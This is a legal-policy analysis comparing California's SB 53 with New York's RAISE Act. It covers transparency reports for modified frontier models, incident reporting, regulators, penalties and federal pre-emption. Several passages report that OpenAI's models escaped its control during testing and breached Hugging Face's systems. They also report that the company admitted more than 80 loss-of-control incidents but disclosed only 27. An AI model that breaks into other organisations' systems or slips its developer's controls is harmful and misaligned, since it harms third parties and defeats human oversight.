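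On 21 August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models could not get around a company's internal controls. According to Constantin, OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to the act.

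In September Lehane (2026) described the request slightly differently. A developer whose model broke into another organisation's systems during development or evaluation would have to send that organisation prompt written notice. This would help a victim that was unaware of the attack, but it would have done little for Hugging Face, which found the breach first. In its later lawsuit against OpenAI, California notes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control of its models only when Hugging Face told it. Monitoring would have been more useful in that case. Neither version of the request would give the public a report on an unreleased model or specify when a modified model needs one.

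Critics also questioned the company's motives. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra staff and technology could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had warned in 2025 about the cost of regulation for small companies. If the new duties applied only above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, most start-ups would be exempt.

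Wiener thinks SB 1047 was a better answer. He told Mission Local that it would have covered the incident, and that critics who had dismissed his warnings as science fiction were wrong. His case is reasonable, given the bill's safety protocols and outside audits, but it's harder to know whether those measures would have prevented the breach. Newsom's office replied that the governor had since signed SB 53, which was "designed to be updated". Representatives Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, said they did not regret it, and Khanna still prefers federal regulation.

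The Legislature has not adopted OpenAI's amendment. OpenAI asked for it ten days before the session ended, which left little time to write and pass one. State officials' November recommendations would go further than OpenAI asked, but they too await legislation. OpenAI has also endorsed two bills that could make outside checks easier. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would create registration and independence rules for AI auditors. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before, and attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities.

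Attorney General Rob Bonta's office was investigating the breach and monitoring the industry's compliance more broadly, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and withheld information from investigators. The claims listed at the top of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rest on older unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

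According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If that is right, OpenAI's voluntary disclosures left out about two-thirds of them. The suit seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the competition law, far less than SB 53's maximum of $1 million. But Bonta is also asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices he considers unlawful, which could matter more to OpenAI than a fine.

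### Too much paperwork or too little verification

The Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, two trade groups whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, opposed SB 53 before it passed. But a Meta spokesperson, quoted in TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, called the bill "a step" towards balanced regulation.

According to Transformer, the industry's main complaints were that companies would have to file needless paperwork, reveal trade secrets and follow a patchwork of state laws. The first two look weak, because most of the companies concerned were already publishing similar documents and the act lets them redact trade secrets. The third is stronger, because a company that sells the same model everywhere gains little from reporting on it under different rules in each state. Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen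 Horowitz also objected that the law would put start-ups at a disadvantage, and he wanted lawmakers to regulate harmful uses instead. But start-ups below the revenue threshold have only the lighter duties, and SB 53 sets no fine for them.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after industry lobbying. ARI, the advocacy group that wants a federal ban on unreasonably risky releases, argues that one result is that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute supports this criticism, because outsiders could compare OpenAI's documents with one another but could not inspect the model or the safeguards. ARI also quotes Newsom as saying that his own law "does a little, not enough".

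Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser and a prominent critic of SB 1047, is more comfortable with a law that leaves the standards to companies. He called SB 53 a "victory for reasonable voices". According to Gallagher, he considers its lack of prescribed standards arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best practices and technologists are better placed to do it. He didn't expect the law to do much for public trust. He told Transformer that mandatory disclosures about biological risk would not make the average American trust AI companies more, but that the bill could still be worth passing. (Ball made these arguments while at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and has since joined OpenAI.)

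Gallagher accepts that legislators probably shouldn't write technical standards, but objects to letting companies write them instead. She argues that audits alone would not solve the problem, because a company with a vague framework would pass easily. Her model is US financial accounting, where an independent board of experts writes the rules, a federal regulator oversees the board, and companies do not choose the standards that auditors apply to them. A similar body for AI could decide how much a model must change before its developer has to publish a new report. It could also revise that threshold as training methods changed, without waiting for the Legislature to amend the act.

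## How New York's RAISE Act compares

New York already has an office that could set a threshold of this kind. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies California's rule on transparency reports almost word for word, but it also creates this office, a state regulator with the power to write rules. The bill that legislators first passed was closer to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and did not require transparency reports.

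### From the June 2025 bill to the final act

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act. Both houses passed it on 12 June 2025, according to the timeline in PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*, but it did not reach Governor Kathy Hochul until December. She signed it on 19 December, a week after President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted.

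According to the law firm Davis Polk, Hochul signed the act on the condition that the Assembly pass amendments she had already agreed with legislators, which would bring it closer to California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed this follow-up bill, known in New York as a chapter amendment, on 27 March 2026.

The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the entire first text and changed the starting date. The first version was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law, so it may technically have been in force for about a week before Hochul signed its replacement.

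### What the first version required

The June text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), classified developers by spending rather than revenue. It defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. A "large developer" was a company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. The final act instead uses California's definitions, including the $500 million revenue test. A start-up that spent $150 million training a model but earned $50 million a year would have had every duty under the June text, but has only the lighter ones under the final act.

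The cost test could have exempted many incremental releases. Legislators defined the cost as the cost of the model's "final training run" and did not explain how this applied to an update. If the extra training for a point release counted as its final run, an update that used $20 million of computing would have fallen below the threshold, however capable it was.

The first version of the RAISE Act was clearer than SB 53 on distillation. A model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. The law firm Jones Walker singled out this provision in its guide to the act, but the amendment removed it, so New York's law now has the same gap on distilled models as California's.

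Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer would have had to adopt a written safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. Both could ask for a fuller version. "Deploy" included the company's own use of a model, except for training, development and evaluation, so the protocol could be due long before a public release. The New York State Senate text also barred a developer from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with critical harm defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the attorney general could also seek an injunction.

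None of this required a public report on each release. The protocol was a standing document that could have covered many models. Developers had to review it every year and republish it if they made material changes. They also had to record their tests of a frontier model in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, but they did not have to publish the records. The bill set no separate duty for modified versions.

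The amendment therefore added a requirement to publish a report on each new or substantially modified model, and removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases. The final act probably produces more public information about routine point releases, but the first version would have been far more useful for a release the state considered dangerous, because the attorney general could have asked a court to stop it.

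The definition of a reportable incident also became narrower. The first version covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 might have met that test. The final definition matches California's, including its exception for evaluations, so New York officials probably would not have received a report of the breach either.

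### The same trigger and the same report

Section 1421 of the final act (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026) requires a report before or at the deployment of a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". California's law uses the same wording and requires the same contents, and a system card can serve as the report under both laws.

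New York's legislators also copied the clause that has large developers describe their own test for "substantially modified" in their frameworks. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* defines "deploy", "frontier model" and a dozen or so other terms, but not that one. The same arguments about the phrase will therefore arise in New York as in California, and a company that wrote a test for SB 53 can reuse it there.

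The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises that companies are not frontier developers if they only use, host or build applications on other firms' models. This does not settle whether a company that retrains someone else's model is one. Hochul's approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), discusses models modified by third parties, but in the context of incident reports, where a developer could explain the limits of what it knew about such a model. Section 1421 does not make anyone responsible for a transparency report on a model that a third party has modified.

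### Where the two laws differ

The main differences concern what developers must tell the state and what the state can do about it.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Registration | None | Large frontier developers file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs |
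| Maximum penalty for large frontier developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Universities | No exemption | Exempt for academic research, if accredited and in New York |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation | No provision in the act |
| State body | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
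| Power over unclear terms | The Department of Technology can recommend changes to some definitions | The office can make rules |

The two laws also have much in common beyond the transparency report. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that New York's quarterly summaries of risk from internal use match California's, and New York's office can likewise accept an equivalent federal rule in place of its own incident reporting.

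Registration is the most unusual part of New York's law. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. A privately held developer must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially, and the office publishes a list of developers that have filed.

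This differs from a licence because the statute gives no safety grounds for refusing a filing, and the developer does not have to list its models or updates. A company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, which is small beside the attorney general's penalties and trivial for any company large enough to be on the list.

### An office that could define the phrase

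The amendment lets the office, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), adopt rules to implement the act "as needed". DIGIT could use this power to define "substantially modified" in terms of either computing or capability.

A developer might challenge such a rule in court, arguing that the Legislature left the decision to companies when it told them to describe their own tests. DIGIT could reply that the instruction only requires companies to explain themselves, and that the Legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures". DIGIT's argument seems slightly better, since letting each company write its own standard would do little to standardize disclosures, but no court has considered it.

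DIGIT could also avoid the dispute by requiring a short public notice for every update to a frontier model, in which the company states what changed and whether it considered the change substantial. Outsiders could then see how each company applied its own test, including when it decided that no report was due. The New York State Senate amendment separately allows DIGIT to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would serve safety and transparency.

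DIGIT does not appear to have issued any rule or guidance on the phrase. On 21 September 2026, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Jones Walker expects intense scrutiny, because the Department of Financial Services has a reputation for aggressively enforcing its cybersecurity rules on banks and insurers. Scrutiny may become intense in time, but it is unlikely to start that way in January, only months after the office's first full-time hire.

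Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that a new research centre at SUNY Binghamton, with $55 million in funding, will evaluate advanced AI systems and work with DIGIT to review companies' frameworks. That review could include each company's test for substantial modification. From 2028, DIGIT must produce a yearly report, in which it can recommend changes to the act.

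DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large frontier developers have until 1 January to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will bring cases under the act. Cristy Phillips, a lawyer from the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead it, and the office is still hiring staff.

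StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) lists consumer privacy, digital scams, chatbot safety and intimate images among the unit's other concerns. New York will still have specialists whose job includes checking whether a developer had to publish a transparency report.

### A point release in January 2027

Suppose a company with $5 billion in annual revenue has a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. On 12 January 2027, after a further 0.1 × 10^26 operations of training, it releases a point version to customers in both states. The new version is above the compute threshold, and the release is clearly a deployment. The only open question is whether the company has substantially modified the model.

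If it has, the company must publish a transparency report by the time of release. One document on its website can satisfy both states, and the company doesn't have to send the report to either. Otherwise, neither state requires a report. The company makes the first judgment in both cases, under the test in its framework, but the two attorneys general could disagree with the company or with each other.

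A rule from DIGIT would change this if it defined the phrase broadly enough to cover the update. The company would then have to publish a report for New York, which Californians could also read. The rule would not bind California's attorney general, but that would hardly matter for most releases.

The company has other duties whether or not the new version requires a transparency report. It must have registered with DIGIT by 1 January and must send both states its regular summaries of risk from internal use. If it discovers a critical safety incident involving the new version at noon on 20 January, it has until noon on 23 January to tell New York and until 4 February to tell California.

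If the company fails to publish the required report, each state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If it also fails to publish required reports for its next two updates, and each missing report counts as one violation, the maximum total rises to $3 million in California and $7 million in New York. A frontier developer with revenue of $100 million would have to publish only the seven basic items. It would not have to register in New York, and neither act would let the attorney general fine it if it published nothing.

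### Illinois and the federal government

Illinois has become the third state with a law of this kind, according to AEI's comparison of the three. The Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Chip Dispatch, it resembles the other two but adds independent audits of safety compliance, which California's legislators removed from SB 53. An auditor could check whether a company had followed its own test for a modified model.

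The federal government might still override all three. Trump's December 2025 order called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that the order does not pre-empt state law, and that any challenge would need further action by an agency or a court. StateScoop overstates the order's effect when it describes it as banning states from enforcing such laws.

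A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hold back American innovation. That objection is weak for the transparency reports, because California and New York require the same document at the same point. It is stronger for the incident-reporting deadlines, New York's registration requirement and Illinois's audit requirement.

Congress could pre-empt state laws itself, but *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that it has done little to regulate AI. The main proposal, the Great American AI Act, would override state AI laws and authorise $100 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A coalition of state lawmakers urged Congress in June to reject it. In mid-November it was still a discussion draft that no member had formally introduced.
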